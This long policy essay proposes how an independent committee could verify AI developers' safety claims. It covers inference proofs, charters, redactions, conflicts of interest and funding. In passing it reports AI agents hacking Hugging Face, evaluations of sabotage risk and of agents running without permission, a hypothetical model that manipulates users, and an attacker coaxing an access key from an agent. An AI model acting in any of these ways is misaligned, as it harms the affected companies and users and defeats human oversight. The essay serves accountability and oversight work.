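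Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model used to test FlashProve, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At its reported speed, FlashProve needs about nine seconds. The table compares FlashProve with Sable, a system by Tomer Solberg of the company MoonMath.ai. The cost figures for FlashProve come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and those for Sable come from Solberg, who also describes what each system checks.

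| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics chip | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Computing compared with a normal run | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
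| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Part of the reply checked | One token by default | All of it, including random choices |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to prepare each model, and the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. For 400 texts of 1,024 tokens, making the proofs would take about an hour on one chip, and checking them would take a little under two hours. That is little time compared with what the committee members would spend. At Sable's estimated cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, 400 conversations of that length would cost about $26.

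The technical limits are more serious than the cost. A conversation with several exchanges could easily exceed 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. Solberg points out that FlashProve's default proof checks only the single most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that somebody cut short still passes. A developer could therefore generate ten replies and keep the mildest, or remove a manipulative last paragraph. Solberg has a competing system to promote, but these limits are specific enough for others to check.

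Sable covers the whole reply but would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so Solberg recommends it for open-weight models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to prove replies from ordinary commercial services, including randomly sampled replies, without revealing the weights. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that the method preserves secrecy is unfinished.

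FlashProve and Sable also replace the original model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. The most likely next token differs from the original model's in 6.8% or 9.4% of positions for FlashProve's version, depending on the text, and in 13.7% for Sable's. Such differences could alter a long conversation. The developer would have to test the version that it releases and uses in the proof, or show that the two versions behave alike.

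Anthropic and its collaborators used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove FlashProve's main guarantees. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Someone with the right training still has to compare them.

With a mature version of this technology, the committee could stop searching for edited replies and checking which model the developer tested. Outside evaluators could also confirm that the public was getting the same model. The committee would still have to do most of the reading, because a manipulative reply can have a valid proof just as a harmless one can. Proofs for 400 conversations also wouldn't show that the developer had left out another 100.

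The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says a key question for any assessment is whether it accurately measures the capability it is meant to measure. In the manipulation example, committee members would have to decide whether a model playing a user is similar enough to a worried person asking about her savings, and whether presenting true but one-sided facts should count as manipulation. Experts could reasonably disagree about both, and if the members do, they should record the disagreement in the certificate.

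## What should the committee's charter say?

In the hypothetical manipulation test, the developer reported a rate of 3%, and the committee measured 9% with different prompts. The developer would probably want to keep the 9% out of the certificate. The charter should specify whether it may, and both sides need to agree on the charter before the test, while neither knows which rules would favor it.

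No AI committee has a full charter yet, but outside evaluators have published standards and signed agreements with developers that include much of what a charter would.

### Terms that already exist

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. On December 4, 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. One condition is that the developer did not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Another is that the evaluator disclosed possible conflicts of interest.

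In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 people then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions. The signatories want evaluators to be independent of the companies and open about their methods, findings and terms. They want each company to bring in several organisations with different expertise, to give them the same access as its highly privileged employees, and not to retaliate for unflattering findings.

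METR, a nonprofit that assesses severe risks from advanced AI, has worked under several agreements. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. In October it published its general approach to risk assessment, including its transparency policy. It applied that policy in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

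Also in October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

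OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Transluce sets out its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Access | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may reveal about removals |
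|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's letter (a proposal) | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for customers' data | Only what would harm intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | The nature of its access and the broader terms |
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and other non-public information | Any non-public information about the developer | Whether METR considered the removals highly relevant to its conclusions |
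| METR's assessment of Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Extensive non-public data, including a private risk report | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed material, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions |
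| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

### The question

The charter's first clause should state the claim to be verified in one sentence, including its threshold, and forbid either side from changing it after anyone has seen the results. Without this clause, a committee could certify a claim too vague for any result to contradict.

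Developers would have to change how they make safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies "are not in the business of making structured, standardized claims" about safety that an outsider could verify or refute. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that discussing auditing is premature without such claims. A committee could help a little by refusing to examine a claim that no evidence could contradict, and by publishing the refusal.

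A precise claim can still mislead if the developer chooses which results to submit. A developer with ten worrying test results and one good one would have reason to submit only the good one. The charter could therefore let the committee add at least one question of its own to whatever the developer submits. METR's agreement with OpenAI divides the choice in a similar way. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The agreement specifies the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it.

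### Access

If the developer chooses which files the committee sees, an honest committee can certify a misleading selection. So before work begins, the charter should list what the committee needs access to. For the invented test, that means the 400 transcripts, the numbered records, the computing logs, the model and the people who ran the test.

Transluce has a good rule for requests that come up later. It can ask OpenAI for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce also states that its access is not "employee-like", the phrase that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used in September.

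Access to people has caused more argument. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations.

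A verification committee checking one claim would need to speak privately to the people who ran the test, but not to read all of the company's messages. One of the testers may know about a trial run that never got a number, and is unlikely to mention it if a manager has to approve the conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and junior employees' misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether inconvenient testimony is published. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm a point and how that limits Apollo's conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

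### Confidentiality and the committee's own security

The charter should state what members must keep secret and for how long. Leaking a recipe for a pathogen would do more harm than leaving a claim unchecked, and even a minor leak could convince developers never to share transcripts again. The charter should also state what members may always disclose, including their votes, which of their requests were refused, and the fact that the committee took the case. Otherwise a broad secrecy agreement could prevent them from disclosing even these facts.

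METR's confidentiality policy, as of February 2026, shows how much routine discipline it takes to protect confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can generate or see its answers. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them about meeting titles on the screens outside conference rooms, poor soundproofing, and betting on public prediction markets about matters they may know from work. A committee's charter could include the warning about prediction markets alongside the medical charter template's ban on share trading.

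The policy also warns against confirming that METR does not have access to something. If staff deny having access to nine models and decline to comment on the tenth, they reveal that METR has access to it. Certificates would leak information in the same way if a committee mentioned redactions only when it had made some, because a certificate that didn't mention them would reveal that there were none. Every certificate should carry a redaction statement, even if the committee removed nothing.

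METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, described in its August security update (METR 2026), a researcher with no access to sensitive data had put an app for managing AI agents on a personal cloud server. AI had written much of the app's code, and a flaw silently switched off the login check. In March an attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its access key to a developer's public models. The attacker used about $600,000 of computing credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal tests use so much computing and partly because the developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill.

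The second incident came closer to a committee's worst case. In May, attackers began probing METR's public systems, apparently for money and perhaps to get at advanced models. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to query a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database should have held only material from non-sensitive models, but somebody had accidentally included output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR saw no sign that the attackers had used it, and believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

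Before the incidents, METR already had strict access controls, outside security advisers and a recognised security certification. It would be much easier to steal data from a committee of five professors using university email accounts. After the incidents, METR hired a security lead and moved its public applications to a separate environment, so that a mistake on the website could no longer expose internal data.

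A committee could avoid much of the risk from a break-in by never holding the transcripts. Transluce's staff, for example, will work at OpenAI on devices that OpenAI supplies. But a developer could then see which files the members open and how long they spend on each, and might also control their notes. A reasonable compromise is to leave the transcripts with the developer and keep the hashes, notes and votes in the committee's own storage, separate from its website. The charter should also require the committee to tell the developer about a break-in immediately and the public as soon as it has fixed the vulnerability.

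### Votes, dissent and recusal

The charter should require the committee to publish its vote count. Otherwise, a certificate that all five experts supported would look the same as one where two of them thought the claim was false. Data monitoring committees in clinical trials hide their vote counts to protect a trial that is still running, but that reason doesn't apply once an AI test is over.

The Forum's signatories want companies to let evaluators disclose disagreements among themselves and with company staff. METR has done this, attributing its conclusion about the speed of Anthropic's research to "most METR staff who worked on the assessment" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A dissenter should also be able to publish a short explanation, with or without a name, under the same redaction rules as the majority.

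The charter has to state how many votes confirm a claim. Suppose each of five members has a 20% chance of accepting a false claim and a 20% chance of rejecting a true one, and their errors are independent.

| Votes needed | False claims confirmed | True claims not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% |

Real members read the same files and could all be deceived in the same way, so the middle column is too optimistic. Requiring four votes seems sensible for a claim that a model is not dangerous, since confirming a false one could do serious harm. About a quarter of true claims would then go unconfirmed, so the certificate should state that "not confirmed" doesn't mean "false".

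Some members shouldn't vote. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1 because its employment question covers only evaluation staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors while evaluating the system. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November assessment. METR disclosed the talks but still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

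Medical rules are stricter. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The two main American heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competitor join the discussion, but not vote on recommendations affected by those ties. A verification committee could adopt both rules. Readers can discount a disclosed conflict, but not reliably if only the conflicted member knows how much a job offer influenced them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" among its protocols, which suggests the company also sees a problem with people moving directly between it and its assessors.

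### Redactions

A redaction in a certificate should remove hazardous information and leave the finding intact. Developers have usually negotiated broader rights. In the METR pilot, each company could remove any non-public information about itself. Anthropic had the same right over METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up the work of "other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk.

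Anthropic may have an honest reason for withholding the evidence. If it has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing the evidence could speed up everyone else's research too. But readers who are told only the conclusion have to trust METR almost completely, and an outside assessment was supposed to reduce their need to rely on trust.

The charter can limit the developer's redactions by listing the permitted grounds. The Forum's list is a good start, although one of its grounds, "intellectual property", could cover nearly anything in a company's files. Apollo's agreement usefully bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The charter should also require the developer to give a reason for each redaction and let the committee decide whether the reason is good enough. Transluce's agreement allows it to appeal disputed redactions to OpenAI's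 executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a verification committee would do better with an arbitrator from outside the developer.

METR (2026) also assessed the redactions Anthropic made to its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted version and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the public reasons for them. A committee could do the same for any report that a developer publishes alongside its certificate.

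Readers also need to know whether a redaction matters. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing "important to our conclusions". The pilot report has nearly the same sentence. Because METR uses standard wording, its very different statement about Anthropic in November stood out.

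METR admits that deciding which redactions were "important" was subjective in the pilot, and that companies removed several interesting details that weren't judged important enough for a note. A charter could replace this judgment with a small test. Two experts who haven't seen the evidence would read the redacted certificate, write down how likely the claim is to be true, then read the full version and estimate again. If their estimates move by more than an agreed amount, the redaction counts as important, and the certificate must disclose that an important redaction was made.

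### Deadlines

A developer that can't veto a certificate may still be able to delay it until few people are still interested. OpenAI can ask its assessors to postpone publication, which is reasonable if a report describes a flaw that attackers could use before the company fixes it. The charter should set a date when any delay ends and the committee publishes whatever it safely can.

In the pilot, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft one week before publication and made clear that it was not asking for approval, though it did make small changes for accuracy and add information at their suggestion. Two weeks would be enough for the developer to review most certificates. If the developer hasn't replied by then, the committee should treat silence as consent, as long as its own security check is complete.

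The committee also needs a deadline. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. A committee that expects to take that long could first publish a provisional certificate that lists the unfinished checks.

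### Bad results and silent exits

A short clause should require the committee to publish every certificate, whatever the result, unlike the French agency cascad, which posts only successful checks. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but the agreement bars it from publishing anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the worst behaviour appears in one of those models, the board's committee will receive the finding but the public won't. A charter that accepts such a restriction should at least require the certificate to state that the committee tested a model it can't discuss.

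Even a strict publication rule fails if the developer can leave before there is anything to publish. In its pilot, METR let companies exit silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. The report names four participants, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew.

Suppose ten developers join an assessment, three get bad results, and two of those three leave silently. The public then reads about eight developers, one of them with a bad result. Even if all eight accounts are accurate, readers will infer a rate of one in eight instead of three in ten.

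A right to leave also affects the companies that stay, because both sides know that an evaluator who argues too hard over a redaction may lose the participant. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

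METR says in its defence that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and it gives the silent exit as an example of how this shaped the pilot. The companies were entering a process with no established template and were about to show an outsider their best internal models and the models' raw reasoning. Some might have refused without the option to leave quietly, and the public would then have learned less. METR also stands by its conclusions and disclosed the arrangement. Because METR didn't offer stricter terms, nobody can know how many companies would have accepted them.

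The argument is weaker now than it was in February, because OpenAI announced all four of its assessors in November, before Transluce had started work. Anyone will notice if one of the reports never appears. A verification committee could get the same protection from a public register. A developer could withdraw during the first talks, but once it submitted a claim, the register would show its name, the date and a general description of the test. If it left later, the entry would change to "withdrawn before completion". Some developers will avoid a committee with this rule, but outsiders could see that they were missing from the register and ask them about it.

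### Correcting a developer's summary

Developers will quote certificates in advertisements, safety reports and share offerings, and will tend to quote the most favorable line. The charter should require them to link to the full text. It should also let the committee publish a correction without the developer's permission if the developer's summary would mislead a reasonable reader.

The word "mislead" matters because a summary can be true and still mislead readers. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied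 a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A clause covering only false statements would not have helped here, since 1.97 is less than 2.

In the AstraZeneca case, a government agency made the monitoring board's complaint public. An AI committee may have no such agency behind it, so its charter would need to give it the right to speak publicly. ARC Evals, which became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023 (METR, *Updates*), once gave a committee a similar right. According to ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, the organisation worried that its experiments could cause harm without proper supervision, and that publishing its full methods could help others build dangerous capabilities. It therefore appointed a small committee to advise it on its riskiest decisions. The members could not legally bind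 ARC Evals, but they could criticise it publicly if they thought it was failing in its responsibility.

A developer will accept a committee's right to criticise more readily than a power to block a release, and the committee can use that right immediately. But it works only if the members are kept informed and can speak without breaking their secrecy agreement. The charter should therefore approve some wording in advance, such as "the developer's summary omits a result that the committee considers important". The developer could have two days to correct its own statement before the committee publishes that sentence.

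### Records and later release

The charter should make the committee's own secretary responsible for its minutes and records. A Merck employee wrote the minutes of the Vioxx committee, and outsiders needed lawsuits to find out what its members had known. The records should contain the registered claim, the hashes, each reader's grades, the refused requests, the votes, every draft, and the reason for each redaction. If a member objects, the secretary should record the objection before the decision and note afterwards whether it changed anything.

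*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar records for decisions inside AI companies, with two rules that also suit a committee. A company could withhold details from the public summary only for a stated reason and a stated period, and could never hide that a record exists. The public would not see the names of people who raised objections, so that junior staff can object without being punished.

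OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, which prevents managers from keeping bad news from the board. But the company's foundation shouldn't hold the only full copy of a committee's file. A second sealed copy should go to an institution that has no stake in the result and whose security is at least as good as METR's.

The charter should give each redaction a review date that fits the reason for it. Without a fixed date, nobody at the developer has a reason to reopen an old file, so temporary redactions become permanent. The committee can release the details of a software flaw once users have installed the fix, and test questions once evaluators have retired them. Trade secrets could become public after two years unless the developer shows that it still uses the method. Private conversations should stay sealed unless the people in them agree to their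 release, and instructions for a weapon should stay sealed indefinitely. A later committee can reread a few of the permanently sealed files each year and report whether the original certificate was right.

### A model certificate

Redactions are hardest to explain when describing them would reveal what was removed. METR had this problem in November and handled it with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, along with short descriptions elsewhere in the report. An easier case came up after METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, when a reader asked what was missing. Sato, answering for METR, listed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and said that none of them had affected the conclusions.

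Naming the kind of material, as Sato did, is usually safe. A committee can add the approximate length, the reason, the effect on the finding and the date of the next review. If even the kind of material is sensitive, it can use a broader category, such as "information about training". For the invented manipulation test, the certificate might read:

> The committee did not confirm the claim that, in this test, the model manipulates users in fewer than 5% of conversations. It agreed with every grade it checked, but the rate in the 400 conversations could be as high as 5.25%. When the committee used other prompts, the rate was 9%. The committee asked for records of all test runs in the month before registration, but the developer declined, so the committee cannot rule out earlier runs with worse results. The committee removed one passage of about 200 words, which describes the prompts behind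 the 9% figure, because it could help people manipulate others. It removed no numbers. Readers cannot judge from this version how much skill the prompts require, but the committee believes that an ordinary user could write them. The developer also asked the committee to remove the 9% figure. The committee refused, because the figure alone would not help anyone cause harm. Four members approved this certificate. One dissented, because she considers the definition of manipulation too narrow for any useful claim about the rate. No member has worked for the developer or a competitor in the past four years. The committee will review the removed passage in two years, or earlier if the developer withdraws the model.

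## Who should appoint, pay and empower the committee?

In the model certificate, the developer declined to hand over a month of test records, and the committee could only report this. A charter can't force a developer to share its files or to sign the charter. It also gives weak protection if the developer picked the five members, pays them and decides whether to use them again.

Developers should pay for verification, because they profit from the models. But someone else should choose the committee's members, and a law should eventually require developers to give the committee access. Most of the institutions needed for this don't exist yet, and the American arrangements of 2026 leave many of the decisions to developers.

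### Money is only one tie

People often treat independence as a question of who pays, but a committee member can depend on a developer in other ways too.

| Tie | How it could affect a finding | A rule that helps | What the rule can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A harsh finding costs the evaluator its next contract | A fund that the developer doesn't control pays the evaluator | Free model access and computing credits |
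| Appointment | The developer picks people who it expects will agree | Someone else chooses, partly by lot | Somebody still has to write the list of candidates |
| Career | A member hopes to work for the developer one day | A waiting period, and disclosure of job talks | The hope itself |
| Social ties | A bad result would hurt a friend or a spouse | The member steps aside | In a small field, nearly everyone knows each other |
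| Judgement | Members share the developer's assumptions | The committee includes people with other training and views | Assumptions that nobody thinks to question |

Ordinary financial rules would have caught the VIGOR chair's ties to Merck, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend such rules for AI. Evaluators would have to step aside if they or their immediate family owned shares in the developer. They also couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate, much as a 2002 US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Suppose a consulting firm earns $1 million for checking a model and hopes for a $20 million contract to fix any problems it finds. The firm has a reason to please the developer even if an outside fund pays for the check.

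Shared judgement is harder to regulate. Kalkar and colleagues cite an analysis in which the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, found that evaluators and company staff often have the same friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk. The Center warned of an ideological "monoculture". Five committee members from these circles could all be honest and still overlook the same thing. In the invented manipulation test, five machine-learning researchers might accept an AI model playing the user without asking whether a lonely pensioner would respond the same way.

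### The dispute over METR

METR has handled the money problem better than most evaluators could, but it still has critics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack, which METR examined, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Other critics object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whose followers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

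These complaints concern opposite errors. An evaluator with friends at OpenAI might judge the company too leniently, while one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might see danger in ambiguous evidence. The two biases won't cancel out, and a reader can't tell from a report whether either one affected it.

METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. A good conflict rule should cover current board seats and also job talks like those METR disclosed in November.

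METR runs on donations and says it takes no funding from frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. But these companies have given it access to models and free use of them, which METR relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Such gifts can be valuable; the donated credits that METR lost to an attacker in March were worth $600,000. If a developer took offence at a report and withdrew its support, much of METR's other work could suffer.

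METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a forum post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It was then open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's rule now seems to be stricter. On its donation page, which mentions the 2026 risk report, METR says it can't accept any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

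The stricter rule makes hiring harder. Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting, especially because AI companies were offering so much money. METR's researchers could probably earn more at a company they assess, and each donation METR refuses leaves it less able to match that pay.

Curi says the usual defence of these ties is that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judge what models can do. This is a fair point about competence, since a retired judge with no connection to any developer might not know whether a badly built harness was lowering a model's score. But a developer can use the same argument to get almost any friendly expert onto a committee, so it should justify hiring people with past ties but not those with current ones.

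METR's disclosures and donation policy make it unlikely that it is selling favourable findings, but developers still decide whether to give it access. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes outside assessment as something developers arrange at the times and depths most likely to be useful. A developer that disliked METR's last report could invite someone else to assess its next model, and METR's donors couldn't prevent that.

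Some research groups accept more money from the industry. Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also has contracts with AI companies such as Google. It created a leading mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI, whose models are tested on it. An evaluator can do honest work under such arrangements, but anyone reading a score needs to know from the start who paid for the questions and who has seen the answers.

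### Shopping for a verdict

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling. Kalkar and colleagues recount that if one agency refused a bank the top rating, the bank could go to another that would grant it. Investors relied on the ratings, and the value of many top-rated securities collapsed with the American housing market.

Shopping around for an evaluator can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. If a developer's claim is false and each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of confirming it by mistake, the developer can privately try one evaluator after another until one certifies the claim.

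| Evaluators willing to look | Chance that the developer gets a certificate for a false claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |

The public would see only the favourable certificate. A register of every submitted claim would reveal the earlier attempts, but it wouldn't stop strict evaluators from gradually losing customers to lenient ones. Even without any bribery, the lenient ones may be doing most of the evaluations after a few years.

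### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose to end the shopping by separating payment from choice. Their plan would work roughly like this:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay fees into a common fund in advance, with larger fees for more complex assessments.
2. An oversight body licenses evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that an expert on classroom tutors can't automatically assess hacking ability.
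3. For each case, evaluators submit a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A separate fund administrator, in which neither companies nor evaluators have a say, picks one of the qualified evaluators. The company can object to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but can't choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the result.
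6. The oversight body later re-examines some finished cases, including a random selection.

Evaluators wouldn't earn more for finding more failures either, since that would give them a reason to exaggerate. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

The people behind this plan work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its independent evaluation, so they could benefit from a law that made companies pay for it. That is a reason to look hard at the details, but the basic idea has a long record in other industries. Kalkar and colleagues compare several examples:

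| Body | Who pays | Protection from the payers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors | Public companies and brokers, by law | Companies that don't pay face legal action | Needs legislation |
| Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, when it orders an expert review | The firm under review | The regulator can appoint the expert | The firm sometimes makes the appointment |
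| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts that Meta has removed or kept | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million over six years | Members have contracts with the trust, and trustees must agree before one loses their seat | Needs Meta to keep adding money |
| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Many companies share the cost | Brands join voluntarily |
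| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the car industry | Separate committees oversee research and review it, independently of the sponsors | Still relies on its sponsors for money |

Meta's trust is the easiest of these to copy without a new law. A developer that dislikes a certificate can't take back money it has already put in an irrevocable trust or dismiss the member who wrote the certificate, but it can refuse to add more money a few years later. This risk would be smaller if several developers funded the trust together, particularly if each committed its money for longer than any member's term.

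Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle. If five members each spent 100 hours on a case at $300 an hour, their fees would be $150,000. Ten cases a year would cost $1.5 million, or $250,000 each for six developers. Staff and security might triple the total to $4.5 million, still far below the roughly $22 million a year that Meta's trust started with.

Time is a bigger problem. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite. If evaluators have to write competing plans for every case and the administrator has to compare them, a developer may have replaced the model before anyone reads a transcript. A standing committee with a budget for the whole year could start at once.

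### Choosing members by lot

An administrator could keep a list of qualified people and draw a panel of five at random for each case. Suppose the list has 40 names, and 15 of them have to step aside because of shares, recent jobs or family ties. Suppose also that five of the remaining 25 secretly want to please the developer.

A developer that knew which candidates were its friends could fill every seat with them. If the seats are instead drawn at random, the chance that friends get at least three of the five is about 3.8%. If the charter requires four votes to confirm a claim, friends need at least four seats to do so alone, and the chance of that is 0.2%.

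The lottery protects much less well against a shared outlook. If 12 of the 25 people have the same blind spot, they will take at least three seats 46% of the time and at least four seats 14% of the time. A random draw tends to reproduce the mistakes that are common on the list, so the list should include psychologists, statisticians, security specialists and others who have never worked in AI, even if they need some training before they can read transcripts. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue for mixing expertise, and add that a team may need people who know the community that a system affects.

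They also suggest borrowing a method from forensic science, in which laboratory staff receive test cases mixed in with their ordinary work without being told which they are. An administrator could add transcripts with known answers to a panel's files to check whether members miss manipulation or see it where there isn't any. This would work better than asking members whether they are biased, since people rarely know.

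Rereading finished cases would discourage carelessness too. If an evaluator has wrongly confirmed six claims and the oversight body rereads a random quarter of all certificates, it has an 82% chance of rereading at least one of the six. It needs competent people of its own to spot the error.

A shortage of qualified reviewers causes the most trouble when they are assigned by lottery. If only eight organisations can test a model's hacking ability and five have recent ties to the developer, three are left for the lottery, and one of those may be busy. All three will probably want access to the same developer's models for other work, so they would still care about its opinion even though it didn't choose them. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Part of any common fund should therefore pay for training new reviewers, or the conflict-of-interest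 rules will exclude most of the people who understand the tests.

Another way around the shortage is to let competitors check each other. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Competitors have the skills and no reason to flatter a rival, but they may want to find fault, and the transcripts would give them a close look at the rival's unreleased model. At most, a competitor might suggest tests for a neutral committee to run.

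### What gives the committee its authority?

Even a well-chosen committee needs someone to let it in. Four kinds of authority are available, and a committee might combine them:

| Source of authority | Who can choose the evaluators | Who must take part | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with one developer | The developer | Nobody | Bad publicity, if the public hears of it |
| Industry fund | Trustees or an administrator | Companies that have joined | Whatever penalty the members agreed on |
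| Licensed verification organisations | The company, or an administrator if the law provides one | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Government testing | An agency | Nobody under a voluntary agreement, everyone whom a law covers | The agency's goodwill, or a legal penalty |

METR has so far worked under contracts and other agreements. These can give it very good access, as when Anthropic showed it the unredacted sabotage report. But Anthropic chose to share that report, and another developer could refuse.

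### The White House accord

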